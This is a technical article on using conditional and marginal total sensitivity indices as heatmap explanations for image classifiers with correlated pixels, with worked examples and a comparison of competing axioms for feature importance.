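# Total sensitivity indices as heatmap explanations of image classifiers with correlated pixels

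## Heatmaps, output variance and the total index

A total sensitivity index measures how much of the variation in a mathematical model's output involves a given input, whether that input acts alone or together with others. Engineers and environmental scientists use such indices to find out which uncertain inputs of a simulation matter. More recently, researchers have computed an index for each pixel or region of the images that a neural network classifies. They colour each location by its index to produce a heatmap, which serves as an explanation of the classifier.

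### What a classifier outputs and what a heatmap explains

An image classifier is a function from images to classes. Its inputs, or features, are the numbers that make up the image. A grey image has one brightness value per pixel, so a 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 features. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Treating a whole patch of the image as a single feature is often more convenient.

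The network first computes a score for each class, which can be any number. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive, add up to one and can be treated as probabilities. An explanation method usually needs one number to explain, called the target. The target can be the score or the probability of one class. It can also be the true label of the image, but then the question is about the data. The methods in this section all use an output of the model as their target.

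A class's score and its probability are not interchangeable. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximised the score when searching for the image that a network would rate most highly as a member of a class, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. Total indices also differ depending on whether the output is the score or the probability.

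A post-hoc explanation describes a model's behaviour and is computed after training, without changing the model. For images, it is usually a heatmap. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, say an explanation should help a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the prediction, and should match how the model behaves, at least for inputs close to the one being explained. The bright pixels therefore need not lie on the object. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct heatmap highlights the road, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) note in *RISE*. In one of their examples, a standard network also reported a cow in a photograph of a flock of sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" fell on the one black sheep. The heatmap showed where the error came from but not why it occurred, and the researchers could only guess that the training images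 perhaps had too few black sheep. Heatmaps typically mark regions and leave the user to work out what about them mattered, as *CE-FAM* (2025) points out.

### Gradient methods and perturbation methods

Most heatmaps come from one of two families of methods. The first uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel's value.

The simplest gradient method is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which colours each pixel of an image by the size of the class score's derivative with respect to that pixel. Computing the map requires a single backward pass through the network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes these maps as noisy.

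Slopes can also mislead when a function levels off. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature increases and then stays flat, the slope on the flat stretch is zero even though the feature caused the whole rise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients to address this. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. The pixel scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

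*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that works inside the network instead of at the pixels. It weights each grid of activations in a late convolutional layer by the average slope of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper. Grad-CAM is still routinely used for new classifiers. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), for example, presents a system that recognises tree species from their bark and includes Grad-CAM maps on a 7 by 7 grid, which is fine enough to pick out the bark but too coarse to show single fissures.

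Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion. They slid a grey square over the image and assigned each position the probability of the correct class with the square there. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left its ball visible, the network's most probable label changed to "tennis ball".

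LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, dims random combinations of areas with smooth masks. Its heatmap is an average of the masks, each weighted by the class score of the image dimmed by that mask.

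Like the perturbation methods, the total index can be computed from the classifier's outputs alone. It differs from them in having an exact definition of what it measures, based on a decomposition of the output variance.

### Splitting the variance

Take a function g of two features, x₁ and x₂, which vary at random and independently, so that the value of one carries no information about the other. The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes g as a sum of four parts:

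g(x₁, x₂) = g₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The constant g₀ is the mean of g. The term g₁ is the average of g over x₂ with x₁ held fixed, minus g₀, and g₂ is defined the same way with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The remainder is the interaction g₁₂, the part of the output that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. With more features, there is one term for every subset of them, found by averaging g over the features outside the subset and subtracting the terms for all smaller subsets within it.

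Because the features are independent, any two of these parts are uncorrelated, and their variances simply add. Writing σ² for the variance of g,

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁₂²

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, trace the idea to Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948 and complain that machine learning has since reinvented parts of it without credit. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' made it a practical tool in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990, published in English in 1993), where he proved the decomposition and gave a random-sampling algorithm for estimating how sensitive a function is to any group of its variables. Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in their tribute *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, describe the question behind the work as how much of the uncertainty in the output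 "is caused by each uncertain input".

There are two natural answers for a single feature. The first-order index counts only the part of the variance that the feature explains on its own:

S₁ = σ₁² / σ²

It equals the share of the variance that one expects to remove by learning x₁ and nothing else. The total index, which Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced in 1996, counts every part in which the feature takes any role:

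T₁ = (σ₁² + σ₁₂²) / σ²

With more than two features, the numerator sums over all subsets that contain x₁. The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and the difference between them is the variance the feature shares with others through interactions.

Summing over subsets is infeasible for images. Hoyt and Owen (2020) note in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* that a function of 784 pixels has more than 10²³⁶ subsets to consider. The numerator of the total index has two shorter forms, which are equal when the features are independent. The first is the variance that remains, on average, after one fixes every feature except x₁. The second is half the mean squared change in g when one replaces x₁ with a fresh random value and leaves the other features unchanged. This second form needs only pairs of model runs that differ in one pixel.

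### A feature that matters only in combination

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let g = x₁ + x₁x₂. There are four possible inputs. The last two columns give the slopes of g with respect to x₁ and x₂, treating g as a formula that also accepts values between −1 and +1.

| x₁ | x₂ | g | slope in x₁ | slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
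| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The mean of g is 0 and its variance is 2. Averaging g over x₂ gives g₁ = x₁, which has variance 1. Averaging over x₁ gives g₂ = 0, since the mean of g is 0 whether x₂ is +1 or −1. The remaining part, x₁x₂, is the interaction, and its variance is 1. The first-order indices are therefore 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The total indices are 1 for x₁, which appears in both nonzero terms, and 0.5 for x₂.

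The feature x₂ works like a switch. When it is +1, the output is 2x₁, and when it is −1, the output is 0 whatever the value of x₁. If x₁ and x₂ were two pixels, a heatmap of first-order indices would show x₂ as black, just like a pixel the model ignores. The total index captures the effect of x₂, because when x₁ is fixed and x₂ varies, g still has a variance of 1, half its variance when both features vary.

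Some features of real images affect a network's output mainly in combination. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses a face to show how occlusion can miss them. Covering one eye or the mouth may hardly lower the network's output, while covering both lowers it a great deal. Hoyt and Owen found a similar effect when they mapped first-order and total indices for a network that reads handwritten digits. They used the probability of "0" as the target and drew pixel values from images of zeros. The map of total indices had a bright spot just left of the centre that the first-order map lacked. The pixels there seem to help separate zeros from twos and eights. The spot faded when the target was the score before the softmax, so much of the interaction came from the softmax.

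The mean dimension measures how far a function relies on combinations of features. It is the average size of the subsets in the decomposition, weighted by their shares of the variance. In the example, half the variance belongs to a subset of size one and half to a subset of size two, so the mean dimension is 1.5. The total indices, 1 and 0.5, also add up to 1.5. Their sum equals the mean dimension for any function of independent features, because a subset of size k enters the sum k times. A purely additive function has mean dimension 1. For the digit network, Hoyt and Owen found mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92 when the targets were scores. The values were higher for probabilities, mostly between 3 and 10 when they drew pixels from images of a single digit. To explain this, they point to the exponential in the softmax, which turns sums into products.

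Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, shows that when a group of features is frozen at randomly chosen values, the squared error, as a share of the variance, is less than three times the group's total index with a probability of at least one half. A group's total index is never more than the sum of its members' total indices. So if the features are independent, a dark region of the heatmap whose pixels' indices sum to almost zero has little effect on the model's output.

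### One image or a whole dataset

A total index measures output variance, so its meaning depends on what is varied. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) divides explanation methods into those that work on an individual prediction, such as LIME, and those that work on a dataset. Like LIME, saliency maps, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and RISE start from a single image. The total index in its original form is a dataset measure. The pixels vary as they do from image to image, so the heatmap describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. Fel and colleagues instead hold one image fixed and vary random masks over its regions, so their index describes the model only around that image.

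The two kinds of map can disagree without either being wrong. At the input (+1, −1) in the table, the slope in x₁ is 0, so a saliency map for that input would leave x₁ dark, yet over all four inputs x₁ has the largest possible total index. Averaging over inputs can make the maps agree. *AGOP as Explanation*, a 2026 paper, builds a dataset map by averaging the squared slope of the output in each feature over the training images. In the example, those averages are 2 and 1, which equal the total indices before division by the variance. They match because g is a straight line in each feature when the other is fixed and each feature has variance 1, conditions that are not guaranteed for neural networks.

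A dataset map also needs images that line up. The handwritten digits in Hoyt and Owen's study are all the same size and centred in the frame, so a given pixel has roughly the same role in each image. In a set of holiday photographs, the same pixel may fall on a dog's ear in one picture and on the sky in another, so its index would average over unrelated roles. Hoyt and Owen suggest that such data may need a different way to trace predictions back to inputs.

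### Neighbouring pixels are correlated

The whole decomposition depends on features being independent, but neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface and have almost the same value. As a result, Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring a small region did little to fool a good classifier, which could fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. Hoyt and Owen needed independence for their calculations, so they drew each pixel separately from a chosen distribution. They concede that real images occupy only a very small part of the space that such draws cover, and that a way to avoid the independence assumption would be valuable.

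Suppose that in the example x₂ always equals x₁, as is nearly true of two pixels in a smooth patch of sky. Then g is just x₁ + 1, with variance 1. Either feature determines the output, so both first-order indices are 1, and together they account for twice the actual variance. Fixing one feature also fixes the other, so no variance remains, and the total index in its first form, as leftover variance, is 0 for both features. In its second form, with a fresh value drawn for x₂ regardless of x₁, the index of x₂ is 1, because the draw produces inputs such as (+1, −1) that never occur in the data.

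## Theory: two total indices for correlated features and when each is zero

The total index can be written as the leftover variance or as half the mean squared change, and the two forms agree when features are independent. For two pixels that always match, they gave 0 and 1, respectively. They differ because of how one draws the replacement value, and the proof linking the two forms shows where that choice enters.

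### Jansen's identity

Take two independent draws, A and B, from the same distribution, which has mean m and variance v. Writing E for the average over random draws,

E[(A − B)²] = E[(A − m)²] + E[(B − m)²] − 2E[(A − m)(B − m)] = v + v − 0 = 2v

The last term vanishes because A and B are independent. Half the mean squared difference between two independent draws is therefore their variance.

Now let X be the feature of interest and R all the remaining features, so that the model computes g(X, R). Hold R at one value, so that the output varies only through X. Draw X, and independently draw a second value, X*, from the distribution that X has for this particular R. The outputs g(X, R) and g(X*, R) are then two independent draws from one distribution, and half their mean squared difference is the variance of the output given R. Averaging over R gives

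½ E[(g(X*, R) − g(X, R))²] = E[Var(g(X, R) | R)]

where the bar means "given". The right-hand side is the variance left over, on average, after one fixes every feature except X. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, credit the identity to a 1999 paper by M. J. W. Jansen and a 2012 paper by Sergei Kucherenko and colleagues. Nothing in the proof requires X and R to be independent. It does require that X* come from the distribution of X given R.

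### Two ways to draw the replacement

When the features are independent, the distribution of X given R is simply the distribution of X, so one can take the new pixel value from any other image. When they are correlated, there are two different quantities:

τ² = ½ E[(g(X*, R) − g(X, R))²], with X* drawn given R

τ′ = ½ E[(g(X′, R) − g(X, R))²], with X′ drawn without regard to R

The conditional total index is τ², and the marginal total index is τ′. The 2 in τ² is part of the symbol, not an exponent. Dividing either index by the output variance σ² gives its normalised version.

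Suppose X is a pixel in the middle of a blue sky. For τ², its replacement X* is another shade that would fit the surrounding sky. For τ′, the replacement X′ is the colour of that pixel in another photograph chosen at random, perhaps the black of a dog's coat. X′ is much easier to draw because it needs only a second image. X* has to come from a statistical model of the images, since no two photographs differ in only one pixel. Hahn and colleagues swap pixel values between randomly paired images, so their heatmaps show τ′.

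The two indices also use different model inputs. The altered image (X*, R) has the same distribution as a real image, so τ² compares the outputs for two inputs that could both have occurred. The other index uses (X′, R), a hybrid that may not resemble any image in the data, in which case the network has to extrapolate.

A third quantity, M, compares two hybrids. It is the variance that would be left over if X and R were independent but each kept its own distribution. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, divide M by the variance of X and call the result "decorrelated LOCO". Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, divide M by the variance of the quantity that the forest predicts and call the result the "marginal total Sobol index", which is easy to confuse with the marginal total index τ′.

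Given R, the outputs g(X, R) and g(X′, R) are independent, but they can have different variances and different means. Their mean squared difference is the sum of the two variances and the squared gap between the means. Averaged over R, this becomes

2τ′ = τ² + M + D

where D is the average squared gap. For example, let g = X₁X₂, where both features are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. For either feature, τ² is 0.19, M is 1 and D is 2.43, so τ′ is 1.81. None of the three terms can be negative, so τ² can exceed τ′ but never by more than a factor of two.

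Bénard and colleagues derived this split while studying permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error when the values of one feature are shuffled among the examples. They proved that two common versions of it converge to 2τ′ as the data grow, but found no clear interpretation for the term D, which increases with the dependence between features. Borgonovo and colleagues state the matching result for any model that predicts perfectly under squared error. An unrestricted shuffle gives 2τ′, and a shuffle that preserves the dependence between features gives 2τ².

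The conditional index also has a predictive meaning, which τ′ lacks. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, prove that the normalised τ² is the share of the output variance that the best possible predictor can no longer explain without X. This is because, among predictors that use only R, the average output given R has the smallest mean squared error, and that error equals the leftover variance. When the target is the true label instead of a model's output, g becomes the label's average given all features, and statisticians call τ² LOCO, for "leave out covariates".

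Equation 6 in Hahn and colleagues' paper mistakenly defines the total index as Var(E[g | R]), the variance that the other features explain, which is σ² minus the leftover variance. For a pixel that has no effect on the network's output, this formula would return the whole output variance. For x₁ in the earlier example g = x₁ + x₁x₂, it gives 0, although the leftover variance is 2, the whole output variance. The sentence after the equation describes the leftover variance correctly, and the estimator behind their heatmaps uses squared differences, so the slip does not affect their results.

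### When each index is zero

A variance is never negative, so τ² can be zero only if the variance of the output given R is zero for practically every R. That means some function h of the other features alone satisfies

g(X, R) = h(R) with probability one

on real data. If the target is the model's output, this is exactly conditional independence. Once R is fixed, the output is a function of X, and a function of X can be independent of X only if it is constant. If the target is a yes-or-no label, g is the probability of "yes" given the image, and τ² is zero exactly when X adds nothing to that probability once one knows the other features. This is again conditional independence. For a numerical label with noise the result is weaker, because a feature could affect the spread of the label without affecting its mean.

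Because a squared difference is never negative, τ′ is zero only if g(X′, R) = g(X, R) with probability one. Given R, the two sides are independent, and two independent quantities that always agree must both be constant. So a single function h(R) gives the model's output for both real images and hybrids. Conversely, if the model never uses X, swapping X doesn't change the output, and τ′ is zero.

This is functional independence, but only over values that occur in the data, because the replacement X′ takes no others. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every image of a set of centred digits, both its indices are zero, even if a white corner would greatly change the network's output.

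The proof for τ′ assumes only that the output variance is finite, not independence, continuity or a particular distribution shape. Since the function h covers real images as well as hybrids, a zero τ′ implies a zero τ², but the reverse can fail. For example, if two pixels always match and the network uses only the first, τ² is zero for both because each pixel's value determines the other's.

As Hahn and colleagues write, τ² can lose the zero-independence property when inputs are dependent, but correlation alone is not enough to cause this. If every kind of hybrid could also occur as a real image, even rarely, then a function h that fits the model's output on all real data also fits it on the hybrids, so τ² and τ′ are zero in the same cases. Two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.99 meet this condition. Bénard and colleagues prove a similar result for τ² and M, assuming a continuous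 function and features whose joint density on a cube is never close to zero. Huang and Joseph state without any such condition that the total index is zero if and only if the model does not include the feature, which is false for matching pixels.

The failure can also occur without exact copies. Two pixels might be either both bright or both dark, while their exact shades within those ranges vary independently, so neither pixel determines the other. If a network outputs 1 when the first pixel is bright and 0 when it is dark, that pixel's τ² is still zero, because the second pixel is enough to determine the output.

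*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) excludes such cases with a condition called "non-perfect functional dependence". It requires that anything that can be worked out from each of two groups of features separately can also be worked out from the features they share. The two pixels, taken as one group each, violate this condition because each reveals whether the other is bright, but the groups share no feature. Even when the condition holds, τ² does not cover hybrids. If a network reacts only to pixel combinations that never occur, τ² is zero for every pixel, but τ′ can be positive.

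| Quantity | Inputs it compares | Zero exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| τ² | two plausible images | the output is a function of the other features on real data |
| τ′ | a real image and a hybrid | the output is the same function of the other features on real data and hybrids |
| M | two hybrids | the output is a function of the other features on hybrids |

### The source of the claim about τ′

Hahn and colleagues do not prove that τ′ keeps the zero-independence property. They instead cite "Extracting Feature Importance from Graphical Tools" by Emanuele Borgonovo, Francesco Cappelli, Elmar Plischke and Cynthia Rudin, which they list as work in progress. In their 2026 paper on permutations, the same four researchers and Xuefei Lu state that τ′ is zero if and only if the model's output does not depend on the feature, and they attribute the proof to Verdinelli and Wasserman. They also assume that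 every combination of individually possible feature values is possible. Images do not satisfy this assumption, but the proof above does not need it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman treat the property as an axiom, requiring an importance measure to be zero exactly when the label's average, given the features, does not depend on the feature in question. This requirement is open to dispute, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes a more general one. Verdinelli and Wasserman state that several measures satisfy their axiom, including decorrelated LOCO and a measure based on the "controlled direct effect" from causal inference. The latter is half the mean squared change between two hybrids with the same R, so by Jansen's identity it equals decorrelated LOCO, although Verdinelli and Wasserman list the two as separate measures.

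Neither of these is τ′, so the citation alone does not show that M is zero exactly when τ′ is. This follows from Verdinelli and Wasserman's assumption that the data have a density, because any event with positive probability on real data then also has positive probability on hybrids.

If the data distribution has no density, one index can be zero while the other is not. Suppose two pixels have continuous brightness values that always match, and a network outputs 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise. The output is then 1 on all real data and 0 on almost all hybrids. M is 0 because the hybrids give the same output, but τ′ is ½. Digital images with 256 brightness levels avoid this problem, because every combination of values in the real data also has a positive probability of occurring among the hybrids.

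A larger difference is that Verdinelli and Wasserman's axiom is about the label, whereas a heatmap of a classifier is about the network's output. A network returns an output for any array of numbers, so its τ′ is always well defined, but a hybrid image may have no true label. If one pixel in a photograph of a cat came from a photograph of a truck, people would still call it a cat. For larger regions, or for images with no clear subject, there may be no right label, and the data cannot supply one. Hahn and colleagues write that τ′ is zero if and only if "the target or forecast" is independent of the feature. The proof supports this for the forecast, in the functional sense. It extends to the label only if the network has learned the label's true probabilities on hybrids too.

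### Three tests of "independent"

Independence in the functional sense is not the sense that statisticians usually have in mind. In linear models both indices have simple formulas, which make the difference easy to see. If a feature X enters the output as βX, then changing X by some amount changes the output by β times that amount, so

τ² = β² × E[Var(X | R)] and τ′ = β² × Var(X)

Verdinelli and Wasserman give the first formula and use the name "correlation distortion" for the way it shrinks when R predicts X well.

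The table applies these formulas to two linear examples with Gaussian features and adds a third example with an interaction. In all three, the output is the target and has variance 1, so the indices are already normalised.

| Output g | Feature | τ² | τ′ | Output marginally independent of the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, where X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ | X₁ | 1 − ρ² | 1 | no |
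| | X₂ | 0 | 0 | no, unless ρ = 0 |
| X₁ − X₂, where X₁ = Z + H and X₂ = H | X₁ | 1 | 2 | no |
| | X₂ | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| X₁X₂, independent features equal to ±1 | either | 1 | 1 | yes |

In the first example, the model outputs X₁ and does not use X₂, so both of X₂'s indices are zero. X₂ can still predict the output well, and at ρ = 0.9 it explains 81 per cent of the variance on its own. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, call this a "bouncing effect", because the feature affects the output only through another feature. For example, a lending model that is not given an applicant's ethnicity can still produce outputs that follow it closely through postcodes, and a zero total index for ethnicity would not rule this out.

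In the second example, Z and H are independent Gaussian signals with variance 1. X₁ could be a pixel on an object behind haze, with brightness equal to the object's own signal Z plus the haze H, and X₂ a pixel beside the object that records only the haze. The model subtracts X₂ from X₁, which leaves Z. This output is independent of X₂, but X₂ is a suppressor variable that the model uses to remove the haze. Replacing H in X₂ with an unrelated value H′ changes the output by H − H′, whose mean square is 2, so τ′ is 1. For τ², X₁ = Z + H is held fixed. Since Z and H have equal variance, half the variance of H remains, so τ² is 0.5.

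In the same example, the normalised τ′ for X₁ is 2, or twice the output variance, so it cannot be read as a share of that variance. It is this large because the haze in the two pixels cancels on real data, but in a hybrid the haze in X₁ and the haze in X₂ come from different images, so the output varies much more. The two normalised indices add up to 3, although the function has no interactions and would have a mean dimension of 1 if the features were independent. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the sum cannot be read as the mean dimension when features are dependent.

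In the third example, the two features are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the value of either feature, the product is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the output is independent of each feature taken alone. But flipping either feature always flips the output, and both total indices are 1. Bénesse and colleagues use a product of two independent features to illustrate what they call a joint contribution, with first-order indices of 0 and total indices of 1. Those values hold only when both features have mean 0, as they do here.

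Hahn and colleagues say that the zero-independence property of the total index "coincides with" postulate D in Alfréd Rényi's 1959 list of properties that a measure of dependence between two random quantities should have. Postulate D requires the measure to be zero if and only if the two quantities are independent. This is marginal independence, since only two quantities are involved. With independent features, a zero index for X does imply that the output is independent of X, because the model ignores X. The converse fails even with independent features, since the product's output is independent of each feature but the indices are 1. With correlated features, both directions fail. In the first example, X₂ has indices of 0 although the output is correlated with it. In the second, X₂ has positive indices although the output is independent of it.

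So τ′ reflects functional rather than marginal independence. A pixel may be black in a τ′ heatmap and still be strongly associated with the class, or be bright and carry no information about the class by itself.

### Nine pixels that carry one signal

Most pixels in a real heatmap have small positive indices rather than zero, and correlation makes these hard to interpret too. For example, a model might output the mean of a 3 by 3 block of pixels, where each pixel is the sum of a shared Gaussian signal with variance 1 and its own independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. Averaging reduces the noise variance to 0.1/9, so the output variance is about 1.011.

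Each pixel has the coefficient β = 1/9 and variance 1.1. Its marginal index is therefore

τ′ = 1.1 / 81 ≈ 0.0136, or about 0.013 after normalising

For τ², the other eight pixels are fixed. Together they pin down the shared signal to within a variance of 1/81, or about 0.012. Adding the pixel's own noise gives a leftover variance of about 0.112 for the pixel, and

τ² ≈ 0.112 / 81 ≈ 0.0014

which is still about 0.0014 after normalising. The block as a whole determines the output completely, so its index is 1. A heatmap on a scale from 0 to 1 would show nine almost black pixels.

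With independent features, a group's total index never exceeds the sum of its members' indices. This bound fails here, where the block's index is 1 but the nine normalised values of τ′ sum to about 0.12 and the nine values of τ² to about 0.012.

The pixels are dark because of redundancy and dilution. Redundancy lowers only τ², because the neighbours predict each pixel well and removing one changes the prediction little. Dilution lowers both indices, because the model spreads its weight over nine pixels and changing one of them moves the output by only a ninth of the change. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing τ² by the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. In a linear model this gives β² whatever the correlation, which removes the effect of redundancy but not of dilution, so each pixel still scores only 1/81. For exact copies the ratio is zero divided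 by zero, which is undefined.

Dilution also makes heatmaps depend on image resolution. If a model averages k nearly identical pixels, each has a normalised τ′ of about 1/k², and the indices sum to about 1/k. Doubling the resolution in both directions turns each pixel into four. Each pixel's index then falls by a factor of 16 and the sum over the region by a factor of 4, although the image and the output barely change.

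A second model, which uses only the centre pixel of the block, shows how much τ′ depends on how a network uses redundant pixels. On real images, its output has a correlation of 0.96 with the mean of the nine pixels, so the two models would be hard to tell apart by their predictions. The second model's heatmap has one pixel with a normalised τ′ of 1 and eight pixels at exactly 0. Both heatmaps correctly describe how the models compute their outputs, but someone who wants to know which part of the image matters would get two different answers for nearly the same behaviour. With τ² the contrast is similar but the bright pixel is much dimmer, at about 0.10 for the centre pixel against 0.0014 for each pixel of the averaging model.

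One remedy is to compute an index for a group of pixels. Both definitions still apply if X stands for the whole group. For τ′, all the pixels in the group come from the same other image, so that they still match each other. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, adding the feature most correlated with it, and continuing in this way, plotting τ² for each group. τ² never falls as the group grows, because fixing fewer features leaves at least as much variance. For the averaging model, the normalised indices change with group size as follows.

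| Pixels in the group | τ² | τ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.081 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal index grows roughly with the square of the group's size. The conditional index stays low until the group contains all nine pixels. With eight, it is only 0.08, because the one pixel left outside reveals most of the shared signal. Adding that last pixel raises the index to 1.

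In a heatmap of regions, the two indices therefore depend differently on where the borders are drawn. If a patch covers most of a uniform surface but a strip of that surface lies outside it, τ² can be close to zero for the patch even if the network relies heavily on it. In that case, the patch's τ′ would be high, but each hybrid image would have a visible seam where the surfaces from two photographs meet.

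## Argument: which kind of independence should force a zero

Most people will take a black pixel in a heatmap to be unimportant, but statisticians disagree about which pixels should be black. Some would give a zero only to features the model never uses. Others would give one to every feature that adds nothing once the rest are known, or to every feature unrelated to the label. Others divide credit among correlated features, so a feature can score above zero even if the model ignores it.

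Two invented cases distinguish these views. The lighting case is the earlier haze example with room lighting instead of haze. A pixel on an object records Z + H, a pixel on the wall behind it records only the lighting H, and the network subtracts the second from the first to predict a label that depends only on Z. The wall pixel is a suppressor variable, with τ² = 0.5 and τ′ = 1. In the duplicate case, two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, with variance 1. The network outputs the left pixel's value and ignores the right pixel. Both pixels have τ² = 0, but τ′ is 1 for the left pixel and 0 for the right.

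A measure that is zero exactly when a feature is marginally independent of the label cannot also be zero exactly when the feature is conditionally independent of it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two small examples. If the label records whether two independent coin flips differ, each flip is marginally independent of the label but depends on it once the other flip is known. If the label equals one feature, a noisy copy of that feature is marginally dependent on the label but independent of it once the original feature is known.

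### Zero only if the model ignores the feature

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms, which can apply to a network's output as well as to the label's average. Under the functional-dependence axiom from the previous section, importance is zero exactly when that average does not depend on the feature. Under the correlation-free axiom, importance may depend on how the feature varies and on how the other features vary, but not on how the feature and the others vary together. Under the linear-agreement axiom, a feature with coefficient β in a linear model has importance β². Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that this last axiom is debatable but say that their argument holds without it.

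In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) argue by analogy with ordinary regression. When two features are correlated, a regression coefficient is harder to estimate and its confidence interval widens, but the coefficient itself stays the same. They want importance to behave the same way, without the distortion that correlation causes in τ².

Suppose a network recognises one class by a watermark that appears on most of its training photographs. Each pixel of the watermark is easy to predict from the others, so τ² is close to zero for all of them. A developer would still want those pixels to be bright, because the network will fail on photographs without the watermark. A functional measure can show that the network relies on them.

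The marginal index τ′ meets the first axiom, subject to the conditions on hybrids in the previous section, and it meets the third once it is divided by the feature's variance. It fails the second. In the earlier Gaussian example g = X₁X₂, τ′ = 1 + ρ² grows with the correlation ρ, while M stays at 1. Anyone who accepts all three axioms should therefore prefer decorrelated LOCO, which is based on M, to the index in Hahn and colleagues' heatmaps.

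The usual objection to a correlation-free measure is that it depends on regions where there are no data. If two features match exactly, the data cannot show which one the label depends on, and Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the importance of each then cannot be determined. Importance is easier to determine for a trained network because we can compute its output for any input, so in the duplicate case we can establish that the right pixel's importance is zero.

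But the scores can then reflect behaviour that never occurs. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs x₁ − x₂, where the two features are exact copies and the label is unrelated to either. On real data the output is always 0, and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, and τ′ for x₁ is 1. The model does use x₁, but whether the pixel for x₁ should be bright depends on whether the network will ever receive images in which the two features differ.

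### Zero if the feature adds nothing to the rest

Angel Reyero Lobo, Pierre Neuvial and Bertrand Thirion argue for a different condition for zero importance in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. Their "minimal axiom" requires a feature's importance to be zero if and only if the label is independent of the feature given all the other features. They call it minimal because it specifies only when importance is zero and leaves open how to rank the features that matter.

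They dispute that importance should always be unaffected by correlation. In their example of predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area largely overlap. Someone who wants to know what each measurement contributes by itself has good reason to give both a lower score, but someone who only wants good predictors does not. For images, an engineer might have to choose which channels of a satellite camera to keep. If the other channels already determine the red one, dropping it loses no information, so zero is the right score.

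A practical argument also favours this zero. Statisticians have developed many tests of conditional independence, some of which limit the rate of false discoveries. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no test for the null hypothesis in Verdinelli and Wasserman's functional axiom. They therefore prove a proposition that connects the two. It applies in either of two settings:

- The label is a number, Y = m(X) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the features.
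- The label is yes or no, and the probability of "yes" is a one-to-one function of m(X).

In both settings, the label is conditionally independent of a feature if and only if m(X) is not a function of that feature, because the features can affect the label's distribution only through m.

A counterexample from Ewald and colleagues shows why the noise assumption matters. Let Y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean X₁ and variance X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent. The average of Y given both features is X₁, which does not depend on X₂, so τ² for X₂ is zero when the label is the target. But X₂ determines how widely Y scatters around X₁, so the label is not conditionally independent of X₂. (Ewald and colleagues draw the variance from a standard Gaussian, which is negative half the time, but any positive random variable works.) A similar case with images would be a network that estimates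 a person's age from a photograph in which some pixels show only how blurred the face is. Those pixels might change how uncertain the age is without changing the best guess.

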